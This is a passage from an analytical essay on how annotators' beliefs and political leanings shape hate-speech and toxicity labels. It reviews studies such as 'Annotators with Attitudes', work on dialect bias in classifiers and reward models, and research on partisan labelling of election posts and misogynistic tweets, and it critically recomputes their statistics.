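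The pilot used only 15 comments, so changes in three of them could produce the whole gain of 7.8 points. If 12 annotators split evenly over a comment, 45% of pairs agree, and moving one such comment to unanimity would raise average agreement by 3.6 points. The two groups also contained different people, so some of the gain may reflect who was in each group. For the same reason, the pilot cannot test the task prediction, which concerns the same person under different instructions.

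The comparison also depends on the inferred verdict. Suppose Ruth and Daniel, the invented annotators from the previous section, both label the "room" comment. Ruth thinks it is neutral, while Daniel thinks it is negative towards migrants and ticks "generalisation". Neither ticks "suggestion" or "threat", so under the rule both sets of answers become "not hate speech" and the two annotators count as agreeing, although they read the comment differently. If Daniel also counts the comment's hint that Malta should stop admitting migrants as a "suggestion", his answers become "hate speech".

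The pilot is weak evidence that the new questions produce more reliable labels, and it gives no evidence that those labels are more accurate. This doesn't make the first group's question better. Korre used hate speech laws from three countries for labelling in a thesis, and found that legal definitions leave plenty of room for interpretation too.

### Keeping the annotator's views out

CDA implies that nobody reads neutrally, yet Assimakopoulos and colleagues use it to write questions meant to stop annotators' judgements from depending on their opinions of what hate speech is or their attitudes to the minority in question.

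In terms of the earlier test model, applying one threshold to everybody should reduce differences in strictness. The scheme probably does much less about differences in ideology, because annotators still have to decide what attitude a comment communicates, and Ruth and Daniel disagree about that. Assimakopoulos and colleagues accept that their first question is partly subjective, but they expect it to be easier than deciding what counts as discrimination.

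Setting the threshold by a rule lets a researcher who wants a wider definition of hate speech include the lower points of the scale without having the comments relabelled. But the researchers now choose the threshold, and as CDA's critics point out, they have no privileged reading either.

The pilot did not measure annotators' beliefs, so it cannot show whether ideology affected their answers. The only hint comes from informal conversations afterwards, in which some annotators said they had found it hard to distance themselves from the commenter's attitude and had felt tempted to mark a comment as negative when it opposed their own. The direction prediction would lead us to expect this, but we don't know how many people said it or whether they gave in to the temptation. The wording of the question may also have contributed, because it does not specify whom the attitude should be negative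 towards, and a fierce defence of migrants could reasonably count as negative about their opponents.

Annotators agreed fairly well about the attitude and the target, but much less about how the writer expressed a negative attitude. The researchers attributed this to the annotators' inexperience with discursive strategies. Annotators also had seven options to choose from, which gave them more ways to differ. Based on CDA, another reason may be that readers have to interpret more to recognise an allusion or a stereotype than to see that a writer is hostile. The inferred verdict depends on two of the seven options, so it rests partly on the question that annotators found hardest.

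Baider and Gregoriou (2024), in *Annotating linguistic features of extreme narratives*, had a similar problem when they reused 149 Greek comments from C.O.N.T.A.C.T. alongside 101 English ones. Their annotators applied labels such as "perceived threat" and "superiority of in-group" inconsistently. In one thread, a commenter uses "normal people" to mean those who accept gay people, and another replies that normal people "don't have to march". One annotator called the thread exclusionary and another called it acceptable. Baider and Gregoriou conclude from the context that the talk of normality does not refer to homosexuality, but the reply about marching makes that doubtful.

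### Agreement on strategies and implied meanings

If inexperience was the problem in Malta, trained annotators should do better. Feld and Wegert-Melnyk (2025), in *Constructing a Gold Corpus of Annotated Youtube Comments*, gave their annotators detailed guidelines, a decision tree and a trial run before having them label 1,000 German comments on gender diversity. The annotators marked passages and assigned each to one of ten strategies, such as denial, blaming, appeal to authority or anecdote. The researchers took some of the strategies from CDA and added others after reading the comments.

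Schouten, Markov and Vossen (2026), in *ToxiREX*, asked annotators about implied meaning more directly. They used nearly 3,000 Reddit comments in six languages, with three annotators for each language. Annotators read each comment in its thread and said whether it might be toxic. If they thought it implied something toxic, they wrote the main implication in a sentence and answered questions about it.

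The table compares agreement in the three projects. Cohen's kappa is a version of kappa for two annotators. Krippendorff's alpha also corrects for chance, and in the German project it accounted for whether annotators had marked the same passage.

| Project | What annotators had to decide | Statistic | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assimakopoulos and colleagues | Whether a comment is hate speech | Fleiss' kappa | probably 0.48 |
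| Assimakopoulos and colleagues | The same, inferred from the new questions | Fleiss' kappa | probably 0.58 |
| Feld and Wegert-Melnyk | Which strategy a passage uses | Cohen's kappa | 0.56 to 0.91, by strategy |
| Feld and Wegert-Melnyk | Where a strategy occurs and which it is | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.41 to 0.68, by strategy |
| Schouten and colleagues | Whether a comment might be toxic | Fleiss' kappa | 0.32 to 0.60, by language |
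| Schouten and colleagues | What kind of thing it implies | Fleiss' kappa | 0.06 to 0.37, by language |
| Schouten and colleagues | Whether the implication fits a known stereotype | Fleiss' kappa | −0.33 to 0.35, by language |

The German kappas suggest that trained people can name discursive strategies fairly consistently, which supports the Maltese team's explanation. Finding the strategies was harder. For passages in which a writer claims to be the victim of gender diversity or blames others for it, kappa was 0.86 but alpha was only 0.46. Some of that gap may come from annotators marking slightly longer or shorter passages. But CDA also gives a reason to expect disagreement at this stage, because a reader who shares an assumption may not notice it.

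Feld and Wegert-Melnyk removed much of this disagreement. They dropped every passage that only one annotator had marked, which raised the kappas to between 0.68 and 0.95, and then left out the four strategies with the lowest alpha, including blaming. The final corpus has 536 passages. They consider the higher kappas a more accurate reflection of agreement, although their project, which was based on CDA, obtained them by treating disagreement as noise.

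Annotators can also agree because they learned the same guidelines. The German guidelines define "denial" as doubting that diverse genders exist or that the related problems are serious. The name presupposes that what is denied is real, much as "the Soviet threat" presupposes a threat. Annotators who believe there are only two genders could still apply the label as defined, and their agreement would show that they had learned the project's terms. A strategy label is also not a harm label, since people on both sides of the debate tell anecdotes and appeal to authority.

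In ToxiREX, agreement about implied meaning was low even though the researchers calculated it only for comments in which all three annotators saw a toxic implication. That left 19 to 62 comments per language, so the figures are rough. Annotators could also have different implications in mind, because each wrote down whichever seemed most important.

Schouten and colleagues then sorted the disagreements by cause, using 47 English comments that the annotators had agreed had a toxic implication. The annotators compared answers, corrected their own mistakes and discussed the remaining differences. All three had originally agreed on what kind of thing the comment implied, such as something about a group's nature or its behaviour, for 38% of comments. For another 11%, their answers differed only because of mistakes. For 23%, the answers differed but were all correct, for instance because a comment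 implied several things at once. For 15%, the annotators had interpreted the comment differently but accepted one another's readings as valid. The other 13% included disagreements that they could not attribute to any of these causes.

Error mattered more when annotators judged whether the implication was positive, neutral or negative, which is close to the first Maltese question. All three annotators agreed on 55% of comments, and error alone explained the disagreement on another 21%, nearly half of the rest. These English annotators were experts, so carelessness or confusion should be considered seriously as an explanation when less experienced people disagree. However, the annotators sorted their own disagreements by cause, and someone outnumbered two to one may have been quick to concede a mistake. The sorting also left out disagreements over whether a comment was toxic at all, which arose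 on 46% of the English comments and matter most for a safety classifier.

Schouten and colleagues also asked annotators about their politics. All three Dutch annotators described themselves as left-wing or liberal, and their kappa for toxicity was 0.32. The Spanish annotators were a socialist, a libertarian and someone who leaned conservative, and their kappa was 0.53. If shared ideology were the main source of agreement, we would expect the Dutch group to agree more. But each language had only three annotators, and the two groups labelled different comments, so one unusually strict annotator or a batch of easy comments could account for the difference.

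## Beliefs about race and ratings of racist posts and African American English

Three annotators per language are too few to show whether politics affects labels. In an earlier study, *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues had hundreds of people rate the same posts and measured their beliefs separately. This design is unusually well suited to testing the predictions drawn from CDA. Annotators' beliefs about race predicted their ratings of racist posts far better than their own race did.

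### Two samples and three kinds of text

The research had two parts. In the first, 641 American crowdworkers rated 15 posts, of which five were anti-Black, five were in African American English and five were vulgar. The anti-Black posts expressed prejudice without slurs or swearing, for example "I don't like black doctors, it's just my preference". The posts in African American English, a group of dialects common among Black Americans, dealt with everyday matters such as expensive trainers. The vulgar posts, such as a complaint about mosquito bites, contained swearwords but attacked nobody.

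Participants rated how offensive and how racist each post seemed to them. The researchers gave no definition of either word, so this was descriptive labelling. Afterwards participants answered questions that measured seven beliefs and dispositions:

- racist beliefs, meaning denial that discrimination persists and resentment of minorities' demands, taken from the Modern Racism Scale
- belief that hate speech harms the people it targets
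- belief that offensive speech should be free
- traditionalism, or respect for elders, duty and custom
- language purism, the belief that there is a correct way to use English
- empathy
- altruism, which the researchers measured by asking how much people valued social justice and equality

The second part was closer to how teams build a real dataset. Its 173 annotators gave 3,171 ratings of 571 posts, about six per post. Some posts combined anti-Black content or African American English with slurs or swearing. To keep the task short, the researchers asked only one question from each scale, the one that had best predicted ratings in the first part.

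### Ratings of anti-Black posts

The table gives correlations from the first part between each characteristic and a participant's average rating of five posts. A positive number means people who scored higher on the characteristic gave higher ratings, and "n.s." means the correlation was not statistically significant.

| Annotator's characteristic | Anti-Black posts, rated as racist | African American English, rated as racist | Vulgar posts, rated as offensive |
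|---|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | −0.574 | 0.089 | n.s. |
| Belief that hate speech harms | 0.528 | n.s. | n.s. |
| Belief in free offensive speech | −0.467 | n.s. | n.s. |
| Altruism | 0.441 | n.s. | n.s. |
| Empathy | 0.286 | n.s. | n.s. |
| Traditionalism | −0.237 | n.s. | 0.252 |
| Language purism | −0.167 | n.s. | 0.106 |
| Conservatism | −0.441 | 0.076 (borderline) | 0.171 |
| Race (Black or white) | n.s. | n.s. | n.s. |

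Squaring a characteristic's correlation with the ratings gives the share of the variance in ratings that it accounts for. Racist beliefs account for 33% of the variance in ratings of how racist the anti-Black posts were, the belief that hate speech is harmful accounts for 28%, and conservatism accounts for 19%. These shares overlap because the characteristics are correlated. Racist beliefs and the belief about harm correlate at −0.71, so together they account for about 36% of the variance rather than the 61% their shares add up to.

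Race was a much weaker predictor. Black participants found the anti-Black posts slightly more offensive than white participants did, with averages of 3.85 and 3.59 out of 5. That gap corresponds to a correlation of about 0.10, so race explains about 1% of the variance in offensiveness ratings. Racist beliefs explain 26%. Only about 80 participants were Black, so the study could have missed a small racial difference in the ratings of racism. But even if half the participants had been Black, the same gap in offensiveness ratings would have produced a correlation of only 0.15.

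Other data don't settle how annotators' race relates to their ratings. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos, 2026) linked annotators' ethnicity to polarised ratings in other datasets but not in this one. In *ModelCitizens* (2025), annotators who were not Black rated texts about Black people as more toxic than Black annotators did.

The belief prediction also implies that political leaning affects ratings through racist beliefs, because in van Dijk's account an ideology affects how people read a post about race through more specific attitudes to race. If conservatism affected ratings only in this way, its correlation with the ratings should be its correlation with racist beliefs (0.703) times the correlation between racist beliefs and the ratings (−0.574), or −0.40. It is −0.44. Assuming that the published correlations all describe the same people, conservatism's correlation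 with the ratings falls to about −0.06 when racist beliefs are held constant, while racist beliefs keep a correlation of about −0.41 when conservatism is held constant. These results fit the belief prediction, although correlations cannot show which belief came first.

### From averages to single labels

A third of the variance is a lot, but it is a third of the variance in averages over five posts. A single rating also reflects slips and whatever that person happened to dislike about that post. These partly cancel out in an average, whereas the effect of a stable belief does not. If each rating correlates with the belief at r₁, and ratings of any two posts correlate at ρ, the average of k ratings correlates with the belief at

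r_k = r₁ · √(k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ))

If ρ is 0.3 and there are five posts, the square root is 1.51, so a correlation of 0.574 for the average rating implies a correlation of about 0.38 for a single rating. The share of variance explained drops from 33% to 14%.

In the second part, where Sap and colleagues modelled single ratings, the coefficient for racist beliefs was −0.185. If the variables are standardised, racist beliefs explain about 3% of the variance. Several things could explain why this is lower than 14%. The second part measured beliefs with one question instead of five, which is less reliable. The model adjusted for differences between annotators but not between posts, so differences in the posts' harshness counted as error. Some of the posts also contained slurs, and under the implicitness prediction, beliefs should matter less when the harm is explicit. The two parts differ in too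 many ways to tell how much each of these contributed.

The smaller figure is more relevant to a safety classifier because dataset builders usually collect only a few labels per post. A small effect on each label can still matter if most annotators in a pool share the belief, because it then shifts thousands of labels in the same direction.

### Where the direction changes

People with high scores for racist beliefs rated anti-Black posts leniently, but they rated posts in African American English as slightly more racist than others did. That correlation was 0.089, which explains less than 1% of the variance. In the second part of the study, conservatives rated posts in African American English as more racist (a coefficient of 0.206) and more offensive (0.143), while racist beliefs had only a borderline association with ratings of offensiveness and none with ratings of racism. Racist beliefs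 therefore predicted ratings well for anti-Black posts but poorly for posts in African American English, where general political leaning was the stronger predictor.

In the second part, people who valued free offensive speech also tended to rate anti-Black posts as less racist (−0.138, borderline) but posts in African American English as more racist (0.217). If they had simply been reluctant to condemn speech, they would have given lower ratings to both.

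The clearest reversal was for traditionalism. In the first part, more traditionalist annotators rated anti-Black posts as less offensive (a correlation of −0.206) and vulgar posts as more offensive (0.252). A model in which annotators differ only in strictness cannot produce this pattern. The test model can produce it through the interaction between belief and content, but it needs more than one belief because racist beliefs had no significant association with ratings of swearing.

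The direction prediction is that readers see more harm in texts that oppose their ideology, but a post about trainers does not oppose anyone's ideology. Sap and colleagues suggest that some annotators associated the dialect with Black people and treated a reminder of race as racist. That fits the view in CDA that readers add their own assumptions to a text, but it extends the prediction beyond texts that oppose the reader's ideology. A proper test would need posts that insult white people or conservatives, and neither part of the research included any. The research confirms that people are lenient towards texts that fit their beliefs, but leaves mostly untested whether they see more harm in texts that oppose those beliefs.

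In an exploratory analysis, Sap and colleagues found that participants as a whole rated the posts in African American English as slightly more racist than the vulgar posts. When the researchers divided participants by politics, the difference was significant among liberals but not among conservatives. There were twice as many liberals, which makes a small difference easier to detect among them, but the result gives little reason to think that only conservatives reacted to the dialect.

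### Other explanations for the correlations

Some statements on the belief scale resemble the posts. One is that minorities have gained more economically than they deserve, and one of the posts complains about not getting government benefits "just for being white". Another is that discrimination is no longer a problem, and a different post calls anti-Black racism no big deal because Italians once suffered the same. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) lists the belief that Black people demand too much as one of four themes of symbolic racism, a closely related concept. A post asking why there is no white history month is close to that theme.

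So for perhaps three of the five posts, the correlation partly shows that people who agree with a statement do not call it racist. Fairclough's idea of naturalisation would lead us to expect this, but the correlation is weak evidence by Stubbs's standard, because the measure of belief and the label are nearly the same question. A separate analysis of the posts about Black doctors and about catching AIDS in Africa would be a fairer test. The second part adds support, since racist beliefs also predicted the ratings of its 113 anti-Black posts, which came from a different source. Participants in the first part answered the belief questions after rating the posts, so some may have adjusted their answers to match their ratings.

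A few inattentive participants could have produced this change of direction without holding any racist belief. Most participants scored low on racist beliefs, so someone who clicked at random would get an unusually high score. The same person would give middling ratings to every post, which would be lower than other people's ratings of the anti-Black posts and higher than their ratings of the harmless ones. Carelessness could plausibly explain a correlation as small as 0.089. It is a poor explanation for −0.574, because the researchers used three attention checks and because random clicking would not make racist beliefs correlate with conservatism at 0.70. It is also a weaker explanation for the reversal for traditionalism, because most of the other scales had a wider spread of scores.

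The sample was all American, 85% white and 59% liberal. Few people in it held strongly racist beliefs, which probably weakened the correlations, since a belief cannot predict much when most people hold the same view. With this sample, the figures should not be read as estimates for the general public or for annotators in other countries.

Sap and colleagues took their hypotheses from social psychology, not CDA, and psychologists had already linked prejudice to a reluctance to call speech hateful. The results can be explained without van Dijk's idea that attitudes belong to groups. The empathy result is even evidence against it, since empathy is a personal disposition more than a group's ideology. Empathy correlated with rating anti-Black posts as racist at 0.286, and at 0.14 when racist beliefs were held constant. Altruism correlated more strongly, but its questions about equality and social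 justice measure political values as much as kindness.

The closest recent follow-up, *Who and What?* (Maurer, Linde and Lapesa, 2026), uses different data and measures of belief. It analyses more than 205,000 ratings from four datasets of harmful language, using models that allow for differences between annotators and between posts. It reports that annotators' attitudes and the presence of particular words both played a strong role, but that the patterns varied considerably between datasets. In the two datasets analysed in full, no annotator characteristic had a clear effect of its own. Some mattered only in combination with the content. For example, in one dataset, hateful words raised older people's ratings more than younger people's. The test model has the same form, but this result concerns age rather than ideology, so it supports the form of the model more than CDA's explanation for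 it.

### Whose ratings Perspective API matched

Sap and colleagues checked whether Perspective API, Jigsaw's deployed toxicity-scoring service, agreed with some annotators more than others. In October 2021 they obtained its scores for the 571 posts from the second part. They split the annotators at the average on each scale and correlated each group's ratings with Perspective's scores.

For anti-Black posts, Perspective's scores had a correlation of 0.29 with the racism ratings of annotators who held more racist beliefs, and 0.17 with the ratings of annotators who held fewer. For posts in African American English, the scores agreed more with the racism ratings of women, language purists and traditionalists, and slightly more with those of white annotators than Black annotators.

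Sap and colleagues infer that Perspective underestimates the toxicity of anti-Black posts much as people with racist beliefs do. The correlations do not establish this, because a correlation shows whether two sets of scores rise and fall together, not whether either set is too low. Also, people who scored low on racist beliefs may have given nearly all the anti-Black posts a high rating, and ratings that barely vary cannot correlate strongly with other scores.

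The difference between 0.29 and 0.17 also narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.056). It was one of 80 comparisons, about four of which would have p-values below 0.05 by chance. Thirteen did, so there is probably some real pattern, but this difference is not among them. The analysis deserves only the weight of a pilot study, which is what Sap and colleagues call it.

Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic all used Perspective to evaluate their models' output and reduce harmful training data, according to a Jigsaw engineer in Tech Brew's *How Google’s forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* (2023). The service still operates in early December 2026, but it will close at the end of the month, and the company will not help users move to another system, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

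### Over-flagging of African American English

Researchers had found that classifiers were biased against African American English before anyone measured annotators' beliefs about the dialect. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, trained a classifier on about 25,000 labelled tweets. It classified 46% of the inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9% of those in English more typical of white users. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained classifiers on five sets of tweets and found the same tendency in all five.

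Annotators' beliefs may be only part of the reason. The 25,000 tweets in the dataset came from a Twitter search for words on a list of hate speech terms. Tweets in African American English found this way would often contain slurs that Black speakers have reclaimed and use among themselves without hostility. A classifier could learn to flag those words wherever they appear.

The 2019 study also included an experiment in which some workers rated tweets as usual, while others first received information about the tweet's dialect or were asked to consider the author's likely race. On a scale from 0 (not offensive) to 1 (offensive), the average rating of whether a tweet in African American English could offend anyone fell from 0.55 to 0.44 with either prompt. When workers rated whether the tweet offended them personally, only the prompt about race significantly lowered the average, from 0.33 to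 0.25.

This resembles the test of naturalisation proposed earlier. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) use the same concept in *Rejected Dialects*, noting that people often naturalise white Americans' English as the neutral standard. If Black and white annotators both absorb that standard, they should rate African American English similarly, and in the 641-person study their offensiveness ratings of it did not differ significantly.

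But there are simpler explanations. Workers may have guessed from the prompts which answer the researchers wanted, or the prompts may have made them anxious not to seem prejudiced. The 641 participants also found posts in African American English less offensive than posts with swearing, which suggests that few of them considered the dialect itself toxic. Particular words seem to matter more than dialect. When a post contained a reclaimed form of the n-word, conservative annotators in the second part rated it as much more racist than liberals did (a coefficient of 0.465).

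Newer classifiers still have the problem. In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) found that the widely used classifier toxic-bert gave text in African American English toxicity scores that were, on average, 1.8 times those it gave text in standard American English.

In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested eight language models and moderation systems on 300 posts containing one of three slurs. At least five members of the relevant community had judged whether each post used the slur in a reclaimed or derogatory way. The systems agreed poorly with the majority judgement, with kappas between −0.10 and 0.30. Almost every kappa for the n-word was negative. WildGuard, a moderation system designed for conversations with chatbots, flagged every reclaimed use.

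Part of this gap arises because the human annotators were instructed to suppose that the author belonged to the group, and a system given only the post lacks that information. The systems also date from about 2024, so current models may do better. Still, one of them, ShieldGemma, did not become much better at distinguishing reclaimed from derogatory uses when Chance and Chang added an instruction that reclaimed language was allowed. Its estimated probability of a violation fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses and by 0.06 for derogatory ones. It flagged fewer harmless posts mainly because it had become less likely to flag posts in general.

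Preference training may have a similar weakness. Mire and colleagues tested 17 reward models and found that they picked the preferred answer about 4 percentage points less often when a program had translated the prompts and answers into African American English. All 17 also gave the translated answers lower scores than the originals. But the translations sounded only moderately natural, and with pairs of texts written by people, nine models favoured African American English and six favoured the white mainstream version. Awkward wording may therefore partly explain the lower accuracy on translated text. Nobody measured the annotators' beliefs, so the lower accuracy cannot be traced to them either.

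### Stereotypes in annotators and in classifiers

In *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Normative Social Stereotypes*, Davani, Atari and colleagues (2023) looked for the effect of stereotypes at each stage from annotator to classifier. They first asked 857 American adults, about half Democrats and half Republicans, how warm and competent they considered a typical member of each of eight groups, including Muslims, women, immigrants and liberals. The participants then labelled 56 posts that mentioned these groups.

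People who considered a group more competent labeled more posts about it as hate speech. Each extra point on the eight-point scale was associated with 3% more hate labels, which compounds to about 23% across the whole scale. Perceived warmth made no significant difference. The effect is modest, but it appeared even though participants had read a definition of hate speech and passed a test on it. Earlier annotators had disagreed about these posts, so stereotypes could affect the labels more than they would in an ordinary sample.

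This supports the belief and direction predictions with a measure that overlaps less with the labels than the Modern Racism Scale does, because whether Muslims are intelligent is a different question from whether a post attacks their dignity.

For the later stages, Davani and colleagues used 27,665 posts labelled by 18 trained annotators. They had not measured these annotators' own stereotypes, and instead estimated society's stereotypes from how closely each group's name was associated with words for competence or warmth in Wikipedia articles. Annotators disagreed more about posts that mentioned groups less closely associated with competence, but a majority labelled those posts hateful more often, which is the opposite of what the 857 participants did. Davani and colleagues suggest that the trained annotators, who were mostly young, educated and liberal, were more alert to hatred of marginalised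 groups, or that the posts about those groups really were more hateful.

They then trained three kinds of classifier on these labels, 100 times each. All three labeled harmless posts as hate speech more often when the posts mentioned groups that ranked lower in competence or warmth on the Wikipedia measure. Failures to detect hate speech followed no consistent pattern.

A classifier could make these mistakes without learning any annotator's stereotype. If hateful posts mention Muslims more often than Buddhists, the classifier will learn to associate the word "Muslim" with hate and will too often flag harmless posts that contain it. Davani and colleagues also counted an error whenever a classifier departed from the majority label, so a label that reflected a stereotype shared by the majority would have counted as correct. To trace a stereotype from annotators into a classifier, researchers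 would have to train separate classifiers on labels from people whose stereotypes they had measured, then compare how those classifiers label the same posts.

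## Political side and the labelling of election posts and misogynistic tweets

In the study by Sap and colleagues, conservatives rated anti-Black posts as less racist than liberals did. This may reflect a difference in strictness, with conservatives more reluctant to condemn speech of any kind. The direction prediction is more specific, because it requires conservatives to be lenient towards attacks on their opponents and harsher than liberals towards attacks on their own side.

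### Support for removing posts

Surveys about content moderation offer good evidence that the two political sides differ in strictness. Appel, Pan and Roberts (2023), in *Partisan conflict over content moderation is more than disagreement about facts*, showed Americans false headlines that suited one party or the other. Even when Republicans agreed that a headline was false, they were half as likely as Democrats to say that it should come down. Appel and colleagues call this a "preference gap". They also found some evidence among Democrats of "party promotion", which is leaving up falsehoods that help one's own party. In the test model, a preference gap is a difference in strictness, and party promotion is an interaction between ideology and content.

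Solomon, Hall and colleagues (2024) found in *Illusory interparty disagreement* that Democrats and Republicans largely agreed about which hate speech to censor but believed they disagreed.

Theocharis, Kosmidis and colleagues surveyed 13,475 people in ten countries for *Ideology and free speech values predict content moderation preferences* (2026). Participants read a post that called people "filthy animals" and demanded their punishment, then chose what the platform should do. In most of the countries, people on the right were less likely to support removing the post or suspending the account. It made little difference whether the post attacked people for their ethnicity, gender or sexual orientation.

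That looks like general strictness, but the effect of politics may depend on which group is attacked. The survey cannot distinguish the two because the post never attacked a group that people on the right might be quicker to defend, such as conservatives or Christians. Wanting a post removed is also different from thinking it hateful, and a harm label usually records only whether the annotator thinks it hateful.

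### Election posts

Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues (2026), in *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd*, asked people to label harm in political posts directly. They collected 97,696 posts from X that mentioned "2024" and "election", written between October 2024 and July 2025. In September 2025, 34 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk labelled a random 1,000 of them, with three workers per post. Workers could apply any of five labels, or none:

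- Conspiracy: the post blames events on secret plots or elite deception.
- Sensationalism: it uses dramatic language, shock or fear to get attention.
- Hate speech: it incites hostility, discrimination or violence based on identity, or makes false statements that damage someone's reputation.
- Speculation: it spreads unverified claims for political advantage.
- Satire: it uses humour to criticise or comment on politics.

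This definition of hate speech is unusually wide. A post calling a candidate a criminal could count if the annotator thinks the accusation is false, so the definition itself allows annotators' political beliefs to affect the label.

Wang and colleagues measured how labels differed between political groups with Cramér's V. For a label that annotators either apply or don't,

V = √(χ² / n)

where n is the number of judgements and χ² measures how far each group's use of the label departs from what we would see if every group used it equally often. V is 0 if all groups use the label at the same rate and 1 if knowing someone's group tells you exactly which label they will give. For a yes-or-no label, V² is the share of the variance that group membership accounts for.

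Political ideology had small effects. Cramér's V was 0.17 for hate speech and 0.27 for speculation, so ideology accounted for about 3% and 7% of the variance. The published χ² for hate speech (111.99 on about 3,000 judgements) gives a V of 0.19, not 0.17.

V does not measure direction, so Wang and colleagues also tested for a trend from left to right. Annotators further to the right applied the hate speech label more often, with a rank correlation of about 0.14, and the "speculation" label slightly less often, at −0.07. The trend for "speculation" is much weaker than its V of 0.27 might suggest because centrists used that label most.

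So these conservatives did not simply flag fewer posts. But only six of the 34 workers were conservative, one of them "very conservative", and only three were Republicans. The significance tests treat some 3,000 judgements as independent, although a few dozen people made them. Three strict workers could account for the whole result. Judging by their agreement figures, the workers applied the hate speech label to roughly 7% of posts. Suppose that three of the six conservatives, including the very conservative one, applied it to a third of posts and everybody else applied it to 6%. If all of them labelled the same number of posts, V would be about 0.21 and the rank correlation about 0.14.

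The published results also cannot be used to test the prediction that annotators on each side flag attacks on their own side, because Wang and colleagues do not break the labels down by whom a post attacked or which party its author favoured. Conservatives may have flagged more posts because they were stricter, or because many of the posts attacked Donald Trump and they thought the accusations were false.

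### Language models as annotators of the same posts

Wang and colleagues gave the same definitions to six language models from 2024 and 2025. The models agreed with one another much more than the workers did. For hate speech, the average kappa was 0.62 between pairs of models and 0.32 between pairs of workers. For speculation, the label most closely associated with ideology, the averages were 0.58 and 0.21. Paying one worker to label 1,000 posts would cost about $130, compared with about $9 for the most expensive model.

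The models agreed less well with people. Kappa between a single model and the workers' majority label for hate speech ranged from 0.28 to 0.46. The majority vote of three models matched, on average, 64% of the posts that most workers had labelled hate speech and 85% of those that most had labelled speculation. Models trained on similar text may share assumptions, so their consistency doesn't prove that they are neutral.

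The workers' politics could also influence the full dataset indirectly. Wang and colleagues treated the workers' majority label as correct and used it to choose which three models would vote on each category. A pool with 16 liberals, 11 centrists and six conservatives therefore helped select the models that labelled nearly 100,000 posts.

### Misogynistic tweets

In an earlier study, right-leaning workers again flagged more tweets. For *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations*, Hettiachchi, Holcombe-James and colleagues (2023) had 109 American workers label tweets aimed at seven public figures. In the first round, each worker marked 15 tweets as hate speech or not. In the second, they labelled 15 other tweets as "not hate speech" or as one of five types of hate speech, such as sexualised abuse. Three of the researchers, including a legal scholar, had already decided which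 tweets were hateful.

| | Left-leaning workers (39) | Right-leaning workers (47) |
|---|---|---|
| Tweets flagged, first round | 28.9% | 41.5% |
| Tweets flagged, second round | 45.4% | 68.1% |
| Agreement with experts, first round | 70.3% | 62.6% |
| Agreement with experts, second round | 68.7% | 53.6% |

If the right-leaning workers had been more comfortable with sexist speech, they should have flagged fewer tweets, and the results of the sexism questionnaires don't support that prediction either. Hostile sexism, roughly resentment of women, had a weak positive correlation with flagging (0.13), although it would be expected to make people more lenient towards misogyny. Benevolent sexism, the belief that women need protecting, had a much stronger positive correlation (0.48), possibly because people who hold that belief take offence on women's behalf. But people who scored high on it also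 agreed less with the experts (−0.47), so many of their extra flags probably went to tweets that the experts thought were not hateful.

The averages for left- and right-leaning workers suggest the same thing. If workers saw hateful and other tweets in the same proportions as in the dataset, then in the first round right-leaning workers flagged about 56% of the tweets that experts had labelled hateful and 34% of the rest, compared with about 49% and 18% for left-leaning workers. The gap was wider on the tweets that the experts had cleared. Although the experts' labels are also opinions, this fits a general readiness to flag among right-leaning workers better than particular sympathy for the women under attack.

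Carelessness might also explain why right-leaning workers flagged more tweets. Someone clicking at random would flag 50% of tweets in the first round and 83% in the second, when five of the six options counted as hate speech. If 60% of right-leaning workers' labels were random and the rest matched those of left-leaning workers, they would have flagged 42% and 68% of tweets, almost exactly what they did flag. 60% is hard to believe, since Hettiachchi and colleagues excluded nine people who failed attention checks. Still, workers who scored higher on conscientiousness flagged less (−0.43), and agreement among workers was very low, with a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.15. A real difference in strictness combined with some random clicking would also fit the numbers.

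Hettiachchi and colleagues then interviewed nine other workers as they labelled tweets. Most put the instructions before their own opinions, because the people who post tasks can refuse to pay. "Do I think it's always hate speech? No, but uh, you follow the rules," one worker told them. Another said that their mood on the day could change an answer. A third was confident enough of their standing on the platform to follow their own judgement. These accounts fit van Dijk's context model, in which people adapt what they express to their role. The gap between left and right grew from 13 percentage points in the first round to 23 in the second, even though the accounts suggest that more detailed instructions should reduce political differences. The extra hate speech options may explain the increase.

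### Political readers of vague sentences

Annotators might also differ over what a text means before they judge whether it is harmful. In *Whose truth is it anyway?*, van der Velden, Loecherbach and colleagues (2025) argue that people increasingly interpret even factual information through their ideology. To test for such differences, they asked about 2,000 people in the Netherlands and 2,000 in the United States to read sentences about a party and say whether the party was in favour of something, against it or taking no stance. Some sentences were explicit, such as "Republicans say immigration should be made more difficult", and others were vague, such as "Republicans say many immigrants are crossing our borders". For half of the participants, an "X" replaced the party's name.

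The distance between a participant's ideology and the party's had practically no effect on whether the participant labelled the stance correctly. For vague sentences, the effects were small and differed in direction. When only "no stance" counted as correct for these sentences, Dutch participants far from the party were right about 40% of the time and those close to it about 30%. Under a looser definition that accepted reasonable inferences, Americans far from the party did about five points worse than those close to it. Hiding the party's name did not change the effect of ideology in either country, and three alternative measures of ideology also showed no evidence of bias.

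These results do not fully support the warning in the paper's abstract that ideology can interfere with annotators' judgements. However, *When Conservatives See Red but Liberals Feel Blue* (2025) reports that annotators' political identity was associated with the labels they gave to a set of Dutch texts, so the null result may not hold for every task.

The experiment partly supports CDA. Participants regularly supplied a stance that the vague sentences did not contain, and did so less often when they could not see which party was speaking, as Fairclough would expect of readers who bring background knowledge to a text. But participants with different ideologies mostly supplied the same stance, which counts against the implicitness prediction. The test is not quite fair, because participants had to identify a party's position, not say whether they found it offensive. Ruth and Daniel could agree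 that a politician wants less immigration and still disagree about whether saying so is hateful.

### Comments that attack one side

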